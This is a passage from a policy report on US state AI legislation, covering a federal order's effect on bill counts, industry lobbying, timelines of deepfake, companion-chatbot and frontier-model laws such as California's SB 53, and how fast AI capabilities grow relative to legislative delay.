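Whether the order appears to have reduced the number of bills depends on how fast that number would have grown without it. It rose by about 530 from 2024 to 2025 and by about 540 the next year. If it would have kept rising by the same amount each year, the order had no visible effect. But the 2025 total was 2.1 times the 2024 total, and the same growth rate would have produced about 2,130 bills in 2026, almost 600 more than legislators introduced. Two earlier years are too few to choose between these assumptions, and carried-over bills make the totals harder to compare.

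The number of laws is no clearer, since NCSL's count rose sharply in 2026 while Brennen's more consistent one fell slightly.

Accounts from legislators and lobbyists suggest that the order's effect wore off. A Politico report summarised by PYMNTS says the order chilled activity at first, but lawmakers came to see it as ineffective because the promised lawsuits did not arrive. The Justice Department had joined xAI's case in April, but these accounts give no sign that it had started one of its own. Jeremy Kudon, who runs an industry group that Andreessen Horowitz supports, said lawmakers became more attracted to the issue as polls turned against AI. Lobbyists have little reason to exaggerate the influence of voters who disagree with them, so his comment is useful evidence that legislators pay attention to the polls.

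The order might also have changed which laws states passed. The White House promised to leave child-safety laws alone, which gave legislators a reason to move toward rules such as those for companion chatbots. States did pass more laws on these chatbots in 2026, but parents' worries about them could have produced the same increase. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, also attributes the move away from broad AI laws to earlier vetoes and objections from governors.

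Illinois is a better test, because its frontier-model bill had no such exemption. The bill requires developers of the largest models to have an independent auditor check whether they follow their own safety policies. It passed with nearly unanimous support, including from Republicans, and the state later adopted it. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the president's threat, saying "we're pretty independent".

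Comparing states by how much broadband money each stood to lose per resident would test the funding threat more directly. If the threat worked, the states with the most to lose should have dropped more of the bills the order targeted, but not more of the child safety bills it exempted. Comparing the two kinds of bill would remove the effect of anything that made a state's legislators more cautious about AI in general.

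### The companies' arguments

Companies have reasonable objections to state AI laws, and the most serious is that the laws can define the same thing differently. Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants and a manager makes the final choice. Under Colorado's new law, a ranking can count as materially influencing the decision. The template that Workday gave legislators covers the software only if it is "the controlling factor", which it probably is not. An employer with offices in both kinds of state would need two procedures for the same software.

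The cost of understanding a law and setting up records and notices is largely fixed, so it is a heavier burden for small firms. If F is the cost of complying with one set of rules, k is the number of different sets and R is the firm's annual revenue, compliance takes up this share of revenue:

share = F × k / R

For example, if F is $50,000 and the firm faces four different sets of rules, the total is $200,000. That is 20% of revenue for a firm with $1 million a year but only 0.02% for one with $1 billion. If the four states adopted identical rules, the small firm's share would fall to about 5%, which is still high. Uniform rules help small firms, but an exemption would help them more.

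The US Chamber of Commerce's 2025 survey of small businesses found that 65% worried about the compliance and litigation costs of differing state laws, up 14 points from 2024, according to CIO Dive (2025). Fewer than one in three felt well prepared for duties such as disclosing AI use or providing human oversight. The Chamber, which wants a federal law that overrides comprehensive state AI laws, asked about AI together with privacy and technology laws in general. The survey is good evidence that many owners expect a problem, but it did not measure actual costs, so it cannot show how large the problem is. Few state AI laws placed duties on private companies at the time.

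This argument is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which cover ordinary employers and lenders, than against frontier-model laws. Anthropic says the safety requirements it supports apply only to companies earning more than $500 million a year. Industry critics reply that the company wants rules that would disadvantage its competitors.

Technology lobbyists have begun to ask for consistent state laws instead of none. OpenAI calls its version "reverse federalism", in which states agree on a common safety standard without waiting for Congress. If that succeeds, laws will spread between states partly because companies want them to match. Popular rules may then pass more often, though on terms the companies find acceptable.

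### Pressure that leaves no record

Public records capture only some of the influence that companies and other groups have on state laws. Colorado publishes a list of lobbyists for each bill, which researchers can't count on in every state. Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill* (2025) shows the list for HB 25-1212, a bill on public safety and AI. Each entry gives the lobbyist, the client, the client's position and the dates, but not how much the client spent on the bill or what changes the lobbyist requested.

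The House postponed the bill's second reading to May 9, 2025, two days after the session ended, so the bill died without a final vote. Its supporters included the ACLU and a teachers' union, but the record does not show who persuaded the House to postpone it.

Election filings are also incomplete. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. On the other side, Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Groups can spend such money on persuasion that never appears in election records.

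Even complete records could mislead, because companies choose which bills to fight. Suppose legislators file 100 AI bills that would each have a 40% chance of passing if nobody lobbied, and another 100 with a 5% chance. Companies lobby against only the first group, halving each bill's chance of passing to 20%.

| Invented example | Bills | Laws without lobbying | Laws with lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
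| Bills that companies fight | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Bills that companies ignore | 100 | 5 | 5 |

Lobbying prevented 20 laws in this example, but a researcher who compared the two groups might conclude that it doesn't reduce a bill's chances, because the bills companies fought were four times as likely to pass as the ones they ignored. If sponsors also decided not to file 30 of the bills that companies would have fought, another six laws would be lost. The success rate of the remaining 70 would still be 20%, and no bill-tracking database would show the loss.

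Governors can also be a target of pressure, since they can veto a bill that both chambers passed. Polis vetoed a 2025 Colorado bill to stop landlords from coordinating rents through software, and Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, vetoed a bill on high-risk AI. Vetoes come with a public explanation, but a tracker that counts laws would not show the changes Kathy Hochul obtained to New York's AI safety law before it was final.

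Researchers could measure part of this influence by comparing the first and last versions of each bill and matching the duties that legislators removed to the positions that lobbyists registered. This would have shown that legislators narrowed Colorado's act before passing it in 2024. It would miss bills that legislators never file. The press reported Fiefia's retreat in Utah, but a legislator who reads about an $8 million campaign against Bores and quietly drops an idea leaves no bill to compare. Confidential interviews with legislators and their staff may be the only way to estimate how often that happens.

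## How long state AI laws took, from first alarm to enforcement

California's law on the most advanced AI models was signed less than nine months after it was filed. It took effect seven and a half years after the 2018 survey in which 82% of Americans agreed that AI should be carefully managed. How long the law took therefore depends on the start and end dates used.

### Six dates for each law

A complete clock for a law has six dates:

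1. The triggering event: the harm, lawsuit or product release that legislators were responding to.
2. The first poll in which most people supported that kind of rule.
3. The first bill.
4. The governor's signature.
5. The effective date.
6. The first enforcement action, such as a prosecution, a fine or a lawsuit under the law.

Legislative records show exactly when bills were introduced, signed and took effect, but choosing the triggering event takes judgement. If the trigger is a lawsuit, it has a date. Frontier-model laws address catastrophes that have not happened, so the closest equivalent to a triggering event is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Nobody keeps a register of polls, so an older poll may exist for any of the laws in the table below.

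Enforcement is the hardest stage to put a date on, because bill trackers usually stop following a law once it is enacted, and prosecutors bring deepfake cases in local courts across the country. The table therefore ends with each law's effective date, the earliest day anyone could enforce it.

| Law | Trigger | Early poll with a majority in favour | First bill | Signed | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
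| Virginia HB 2678, sexual deepfakes | Late 2017, deepfakes spread online | Early 2019 | January 2019 | March 2019 | July 1, 2019 |
| California AB 730, election deepfakes | Late 2017 | Early 2019 | 2019 | October 2019 | January 1, 2020 |
| New York companion chatbot law | October 2024, lawsuit over a teenager's death | 2026 | 2025, in the state budget | May 2025 | November 5, 2025 |
| California SB 243, companion chatbots | October 2024 | 2026 | January 30, 2025 | October 13, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
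| California SB 1047, frontier models | November 2022, ChatGPT | May 2024 | February 7, 2024 | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Never |
| California SB 53, frontier models | November 2022 | May 2024 | January 7, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, frontier models | November 2022 | May 2024, in California | March 27, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, frontier models | November 2022 | May 2024, in California | May 11, 2026 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; main duties 2028 |

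Legislators had already filed a bill on each of the three subjects when these polls were conducted. Pollsters need a proposal to ask about, and a bill's advocates often pay for the poll. The date of the first poll is therefore weak evidence of when people formed their opinions.

### Deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes first appeared in 2017, according to MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). In 2018, US senators considered the first bills to mention deepfakes, and state legislators followed in 2019, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States*.

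Three states passed laws that year. Virginia added deepfakes to its existing ban on "revenge porn". Texas made it a crime to fabricate a deceptive video in order to injure a candidate or influence an election, according to Thomson Reuters. California passed one law letting victims of sexual deepfakes sue and another restricting deepfakes of candidates. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025), in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, name the same three states as the first to act.

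By early 2019, 77% of Americans already wanted steps to restrict altered videos and images meant to mislead, according to the Pew Research Center. But few other states acted for the next four years. MultiState's history of sexual deepfake laws lists only Hawaii and Georgia between 2019 and 2023. Five more states followed in 2023, and 22 states passed 29 such laws in 2024.

Between January and July 2025, 13 of the 18 states without a law on sexual deepfakes passed one, raising the total from 32 to 45, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025). By July 2026 the total was 48, and 49 states had a deepfake law of some kind, as Ryan (2026) reports in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*.

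A change in opinion is unlikely to explain this pattern, because most people already wanted restrictions in 2019. The harm grew much faster. MultiState cites independent researchers who counted 113,000 deepfakes uploaded to 35 sexual deepfake websites in the first nine months of 2023, 54% more than in all of 2022. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law* attributes a jump in bills in 2023 to new tools that let anyone with an internet connection make a convincing fake. Among states whose sessions follow the calendar year, it counts one deepfake bill in 2022, 59 in 2023, 42 in 2024 and 125 in 2025.

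CAID lists more than 400 deepfake bills since 2019, but its count of how many passed is much less reliable. It lists about two dozen as enacted, while Ballotpedia's *State Deepfake Laws Hit Record Pace* (2025) counts 174 laws. CAID also lists no deepfake bills in Michigan, where Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed two in August 2025, according to 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*.

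CAID's explanation of why deepfake bills outpaced general AI rules is more convincing. The victim is easy to identify and the harm easy to picture. Most states already had a law against sharing intimate images without consent, so legislators could add a few words to it. Rules on election deepfakes fit into existing election law in the same way.

Companies also had less reason to fight these laws, because most of them punish the person who makes or shares the fake. Of the 64 deepfake laws that states had passed in 2025 by July 10, 42 concerned sexual images, eight concerned political messages, and only nine regulated technology companies. Both parties passed deepfake laws, with 80 in states under full Republican control and 69 in states under full Democratic control, according to Ballotpedia. Because these laws are popular and also put little burden on industry, it is impossible to tell from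 their rapid spread since 2023 which of the two mattered more.

Election deepfake laws spread as a presidential election approached. Only five states had one before 2024, and more than 25 had one by the time Haynes Boone published *As Deepfakes Proliferate, Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace*, according to that article. Ryan counts 33 by July 2026. Most allow political deepfakes that carry a label, but four states ban them even when labeled.

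Courts have been harder on laws against political deepfakes than on laws against sexual deepfakes, because political speech has strong constitutional protection. A federal judge struck down California's ban in 2025, and the state has appealed. Laws in Massachusetts and Hawaii are also no longer in effect. The Program for Public Consultation found almost as much support for banning deepfakes in campaign advertisements as for labelling deepfakes. A state can therefore quickly pass a law that a large majority supports and then be unable to enforce it.

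### Companion chatbots

In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and the case received national attention.

New York acted first. In May 2025, less than seven months after the lawsuit, Governor Kathy Hochul signed rules on companion chatbots as part of the state budget. Operators must remind users that they are not talking to a person and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The state could act this quickly because the rules were in the budget, so legislators did not need to move a separate bill through both chambers.

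California's SB 243 passed as an ordinary bill. Its sponsor, state senator Steve Padilla, filed it in January 2025, Garcia campaigned for it, and Newsom signed it in October. It requires disclosures and safety procedures similar to New York's, with extra protections for users the operator knows are children. People harmed by a violation can sue, so the first enforcement action could be a private lawsuit. In New York, the attorney general enforces the law.

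In August 2025, shortly before the California legislature's final votes, the parents of another teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Measured from that lawsuit, California's response took less than two months, but the bill was already seven months old when the parents sued.

Other states followed in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, up from nearly 100 earlier in the year. It compares them on 19 kinds of provision, including age checks, parental consent, limits on features that maximise engagement, and independent audits. By July 1, 14 had become law.

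Public support was probably strong throughout. Toscano and Stone found strong support for fines in such cases, but they published their survey after both states had acted, and no earlier poll shows support rising after the first lawsuit. The lawsuits explain the timing better than a change in public opinion does, because they made the danger specific and gave legislators a witness who could describe it.

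### SB 1047 and its polls

California's frontier-model legislation began in September 2023, when state senator Scott Wiener proposed an outline bill, SB 294, according to the article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. He filed the full bill, SB 1047, on February 7, 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million.

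SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down completely, and hire an outside auditor, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers planned to train such a model. If a model caused death, injury or serious damage, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

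Several groups polled Californians on the bill in 2024, and their results differed by almost 50 points. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described the duty to test models and add safeguards but gave no argument against it. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, told respondents that small startups could face tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't follow "orders from state bureaucrats". This was misleading, since few small startups could spend $100 million training a model.

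The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which supported California's SB 1047, ran several polls on the bill. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) reports the July result. AIPI wrote the questions for *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. The main question listed the bill's duties and then gave each side's arguments.

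| Poll, 2024 | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Companies must test for catastrophic risks and add safeguards | 77% | Not published |
| Future of Life Institute, July | AIPI's description of the bill | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | A new agency, fines for startups, and jobs leaving the state | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, September | The bill's duties, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

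The September poll gives the best estimate of support, because someone who disliked the bill helped to word it. Even in that poll, support depended on what people had just read. When the pollsters named prominent supporters and opponents, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents. Most Californians probably favoured the bill, but many did not hold that view firmly.

Wiener weakened the bill before its final votes. On August 15, after talks with industry, he dropped a proposed new regulator and replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, according to Tech Policy Press. He also limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. The amended bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. AIPI's *Poll* found that 65% supported the bill as written and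 that most did not want it to be less aggressive.

The Senate passed the stronger version of the bill 32 to 1 in May and the weaker one 30 to 9 in August (Bustamante 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). Opposition grew even though concessions had weakened the bill, which suggests that the industry's campaign was changing senators' minds.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's co-sponsors, had appealed to him 11 days before the veto in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

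### Which duties survived

Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, which they published in June 2025. Wiener had filed SB 53 that January with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. He added the main safety duties in July, using the experts' report. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records the final votes as 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate.

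The committee's analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and lists the changes legislators made to answer opponents. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the annual revenue threshold for a developer to face the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. Anthropic supported the bill, and most industry trade groups opposed it or asked for further changes.

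New York's RAISE Act took a similar path. Legislators passed it in June 2025, and Hochul signed it on December 19 after negotiating changes that aligned it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, narrowed the law's scope, reduced its penalties and moved its start to January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), says the act passed despite "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms".

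The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared these laws in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026). The table combines its findings with the committee's analysis and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
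| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, but not for contractors | No | Yes, with stronger internal reporting |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

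All three laws kept requirements that developers write and publish a safety plan, assess the risks of new models and report serious incidents. Leading developers had already promised to do much of this. CSIS concludes that the strictest versions of frontier legislation failed and that modest versions, close to what companies already did, became law.

This conclusion rests on only three laws and one veto. SB 1047 also passed both chambers, so a different governor might have signed it. Newsom's veto message does not fully explain SB 53, the law that replaced the bill. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

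Lobbying is one explanation for the lighter laws. Another is that legislators came to believe detailed rules would soon be outdated. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends mandatory transparency for that reason.

Polls suggest most people wanted stronger laws than those that passed. In the Carnegie Endowment's survey, conducted while SB 53 was before the legislature, Californians thought the government should require companies to test their most advanced systems and to publish detailed plans for preventing harm. SB 53 requires the plans but lets each company decide what testing its plan includes. Carnegie's president helped lead the governor's expert group, though the survey's findings are similar to those of other polls.

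### Illinois and the spread of the California text

Illinois shows how fast a state can move when it can copy another state's text. Official records make the law look slow because legislators filed SB 315 on January 24, 2025, but the bill then concerned predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). State senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first AI text on May 11, 2026. Her second amendment replaced "everything after the enacting clause", according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*.

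LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that both chambers had passed the AI text by May 29, 18 days after it was filed, by votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The governor signed the law 56 days after the AI text was filed and 528 days after the bill's official filing date, so using only the official date would overstate the lag about ninefold. Neither figure captures the whole history, since Illinois legislators had considered a different frontier-model bill, HB 3506, in 2025.

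Davis Wright Tremaine says the three laws share one template. They define catastrophic risk almost identically, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed his state's version on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

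Parts of the text are older, such as the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. CSIS says Michigan and Massachusetts legislators are considering bills with a similar structure. SB 53 had been in effect for only about four months when Edly-Allen filed her amendment, so Illinois had little chance to learn from its results. Legislators more likely wanted to give developers the same rules in each state, or to follow California's example.

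Illinois, however, is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit every year, a duty that opponents had removed from both earlier laws. This is the strongest evidence against the view that only rules close to industry practice can pass.

According to the Daily Herald, legislators amended the bill to answer concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. They clarified what an audit must cover and ruled out private lawsuits. They also gave developers until January 1, 2028 to start publishing their safety plans and undergoing audits, a year after the law formally takes effect. Colorado also postponed its AI act, then replaced it before it took effect.

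### What the answer depends on

The next table measures the laws that have a signature and an effective date. For the frontier-model laws, the trigger is ChatGPT's release.

| Law | Filing to signature | Signature to effect | Trigger to effect | 2018 survey to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, sexual deepfakes | 2 months | 3 months | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
| New York, companion chatbots | Passed in the budget | 6 months | 1.0 year | 7.4 years |
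| California SB 243, companion chatbots | 8 months | 3 months | 1.2 years | 7.5 years |
| California SB 53, frontier models | 9 months | 3 months | 3.1 years | 7.5 years |
| New York RAISE Act, frontier models | 9 months | 12 months | 4.1 years | 8.5 years |
| Illinois SB 315, frontier models | 2 months | 6 months | 4.1 years | 8.5 years |

All of these laws were signed less than ten months after they were filed, because a bill dies if it doesn't pass within a session or two. The other columns vary much more. Chatbot laws took effect within about a year of the first lawsuit, during the next legislative session. Frontier-model laws had no comparable event to prompt them and took three to four years from ChatGPT's release.

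Counting from the 2018 survey overstates how slow legislatures were. People who wanted AI "carefully managed" that year had not seen the chatbots or large models that the later laws cover, so no legislature could have written those laws then. Counting from a dramatic event makes legislatures look too fast, because researchers choose the event by looking back from a law and so leave out the many harmful incidents that led to no legislation.

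A fairer starting point is the date by which both the harm had appeared and a poll had found majority support for a rule against it. For sexual deepfakes, that was 2019. The first law came that same year, but the 25th state did not act until 2024. For frontier models, it was May 2024. California's law took effect 19 months later, and 47 states still have no comparable law.

Only an enacted law can have a complete timeline from first alarm to enforcement, so every average is biased toward the states that acted quickly. By the end of 2022, for example, four states on MultiState's list had laws on sexual deepfakes. Virginia and California had acted two years after the first deepfakes appeared in 2017, and Hawaii and Georgia after four, for an average lag of three years. But it took until 2024 for half the states to have such a law, so the median lag was about seven years.

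Frontier-model laws are now at the stage deepfake laws had reached in 2022. The three laws' effective dates, past and future, average 3.8 years after ChatGPT's release, but that average leaves out the states that have not acted. Event history analysis avoids this error by keeping those states in the data.

Failed bills cause a similar error within a single state. SB 53's official record covers the nine months from its filing to its signature, but most of the argument over it took place during SB 1047, an earlier bill that was vetoed. California took almost 20 months from the day Wiener filed SB 1047 to enact a frontier-model law, which was much weaker than the one he first proposed.

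## What the delay means for fast-moving AI risks

Scott Wiener filed SB 53, California's frontier-model law, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. Over that year, leading AI models went from completing programming tasks that take a person 40 minutes to completing tasks that take six hours. A law can therefore end up covering models quite different from those its sponsors had in mind.

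### The pace of AI in late 2026

The task lengths come from the newsletter Understanding AI, which compares models by how long a human programmer would need for the hardest tasks each model can finish. The newsletter's most recent estimate is from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

| Model | Release | Length of task | Stage of California's legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022, in ChatGPT | 30 seconds | No bill |
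| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Six months before Wiener's outline bill |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | The month before Wiener filed SB 53 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | The month before Newsom signed it |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours | The month before it took effect |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | The month after it took effect |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the length of tasks AI models could complete doubled about every five months, and in the last six months of that period it doubled every three. Newer models are harder to place on this scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

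METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these estimates.

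*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of AI research, how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Each model worked on eight open-ended research problems. The model proposed each experiment, and a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a given score and a model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

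The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

### Thirty-two-fold growth in 15 months

If a measure doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of:

G = 2^(t/d)

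If a bill takes nine months to pass, as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act did, and its duties begin six months after the governor signs it, a measure that doubles every three months would grow 32-fold over those 15 months. If a harm emerged in Texas just after a regular session, the law might take 25 months, and the same measure would grow more than 300-fold.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time and on what the researchers measured.

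| TasteVal measure | Doubling time | Growth in 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, best estimate | 3.0 months | 32-fold |
| Efficiency, fast end of the confidence interval | 1.7 months | About 450-fold |
| Efficiency, slow end of the confidence interval | 5.0 months | 8-fold |
| Quality of the final result, whatever the computing used | 14.6 months | 2-fold |

The quality of the models' final results showed no acceleration. The three-month figure is also based on less than a year of model releases, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, easily checked results.

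A 32-fold gain in efficiency speeds up research by much less than 32-fold when only part of the work gets faster. If experiments take up half of a project's time, for example, making only them 32 times as fast cuts the total to 0.5 + 0.5/32, or about 52% of the original time, so the project goes about twice as fast. The danger a model poses to the public does not rise 32-fold either, because it also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards its developer has built and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

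Risk can also rise faster than a model's ability. If a model can do nine of the ten steps in a serious cyberattack, an unskilled attacker may still fail, but a small improvement that covers the tenth step could make the attack possible. Policymakers can't tell from a smooth growth curve in ability when such a jump in risk will come.

The speed of adoption also matters, and the evidence on it is mixed. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, safety-critical fields adopt AI methods decades after researchers invent them, partly because models fail in unexpected ways. For example, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases. But in *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. In either case, criminals have less reason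 to wait because they don't need an organisation's approval to use a new tool.

A number or a list of dangerous abilities that legislators write into a bill may be badly out of date by the time the law takes effect. The delay is a much smaller problem for rules whose subject changes slowly, such as a ban on sexual deepfakes.

### Laws that can change between sessions

Legislators can use five kinds of clause to keep a statute current without passing a new one each year.

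| Device | What the clause orders | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated rule-making | The attorney general writes the detailed rules | Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions |
| Review of thresholds | A state department recommends updates to the law every year | California's SB 53 |
| Incident reporting | Developers report serious incidents within 72 hours | New York's RAISE Act |
| Sunset | The law expires on a set date unless legislators extend it | Utah's AI statute |
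| Duty to follow one's own plan | Developers publish a safety plan and keep to it | California's SB 53 |

Delegated rule-making lets an agency act while the legislature is out of session, but writing rules is also slow. Colorado's attorney general was still collecting comments on draft rules more than five months after the governor signed the 2026 law. Agencies also need expert staff, and most of the people who write the rules are not elected. Wiener dropped a proposed regulator from SB 1047 after talks with industry, so bills that delegate rule-making may be hard to pass.

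A computing threshold needs review because it measures computing rather than danger. The threshold in the three frontier-model laws, 10²⁶ operations, dates from 2023. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model matching one that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need only an eighth as many in 2026 and escape the laws. European rules set lower thresholds and also let officials designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, according to CSIS. That closes the gap but makes it harder for companies to know whether the rules cover them. California's annual review only produces recommendations, so legislators still have to pass a bill to change the definitions. Anything that doubles every three months would also grow 16-fold between annual reviews.

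Incident reports reach officials within days, and their content changes with the technology. But they come only after something has gone wrong, and the developer usually decides whether an event is serious enough to report. A report is also useful only if someone can act on it. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect the capacity to respond when prevention fails.

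A sunset clause forces legislators to look at a law again. But the law expires unless they pass an extension, and most bills die because nobody acts on them. Opponents who could not defeat the law when it was popular only have to delay the extension until the law expires.

The duty to follow a published safety plan adapts fastest, because a company can revise its plan whenever it learns something. But the company also decides what counts as a warning sign. Anthropic's plan has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed that threshold already. In a document published in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of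 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called a speed-up of more than twofold plausible.

Outside review is the obvious remedy, but it has drawbacks. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the federal FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed reviewer to assess their safety plans every six months and send the results to the Commerce Department. Each developer would choose its own reviewer, which would give reviewers a reason to be lenient. Illinois, which requires yearly audits from 2028, could be the first state to learn how well such reviews work.

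### The case for acting quickly

Slow legislation leaves people unprotected while a harm grows. Half the states had no law on sexual deepfakes until 2024, seven years after the first such deepfakes appeared.

Delay also lets companies set the norms. According to CSIS, the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed in Seoul in May 2024 included the main duties that the state frontier-model laws later imposed. Companies may know best which duties are workable, but they have also had years to make their preferred version the starting point for legislation.

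Competition makes voluntary restraint harder to sustain. In 2026, Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that bound every company would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of delaying.

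Three states had deepfake laws by the end of 2019, but the number of deepfakes kept growing. Website operators can serve users in every state from a place where they face little legal risk, so the few states that act quickly may protect their residents only slightly. The number of deepfakes might have grown even faster without the laws, but nobody has measured that.

### The case for waiting

Hurried laws can contain mistakes. According to R Street, which opposes most state AI rules, California's legislature required large online platforms to label AI-generated content in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom then asked legislators to fix the law before it took effect, because of "unintended consequences" and risks to users' privacy. R Street also warns that the definitions in AI laws will become outdated. Many chatbot laws are written for people typing to a program on a screen, and a requirement to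 interrupt users with reminders could hamper future devices that help people hear or remember.

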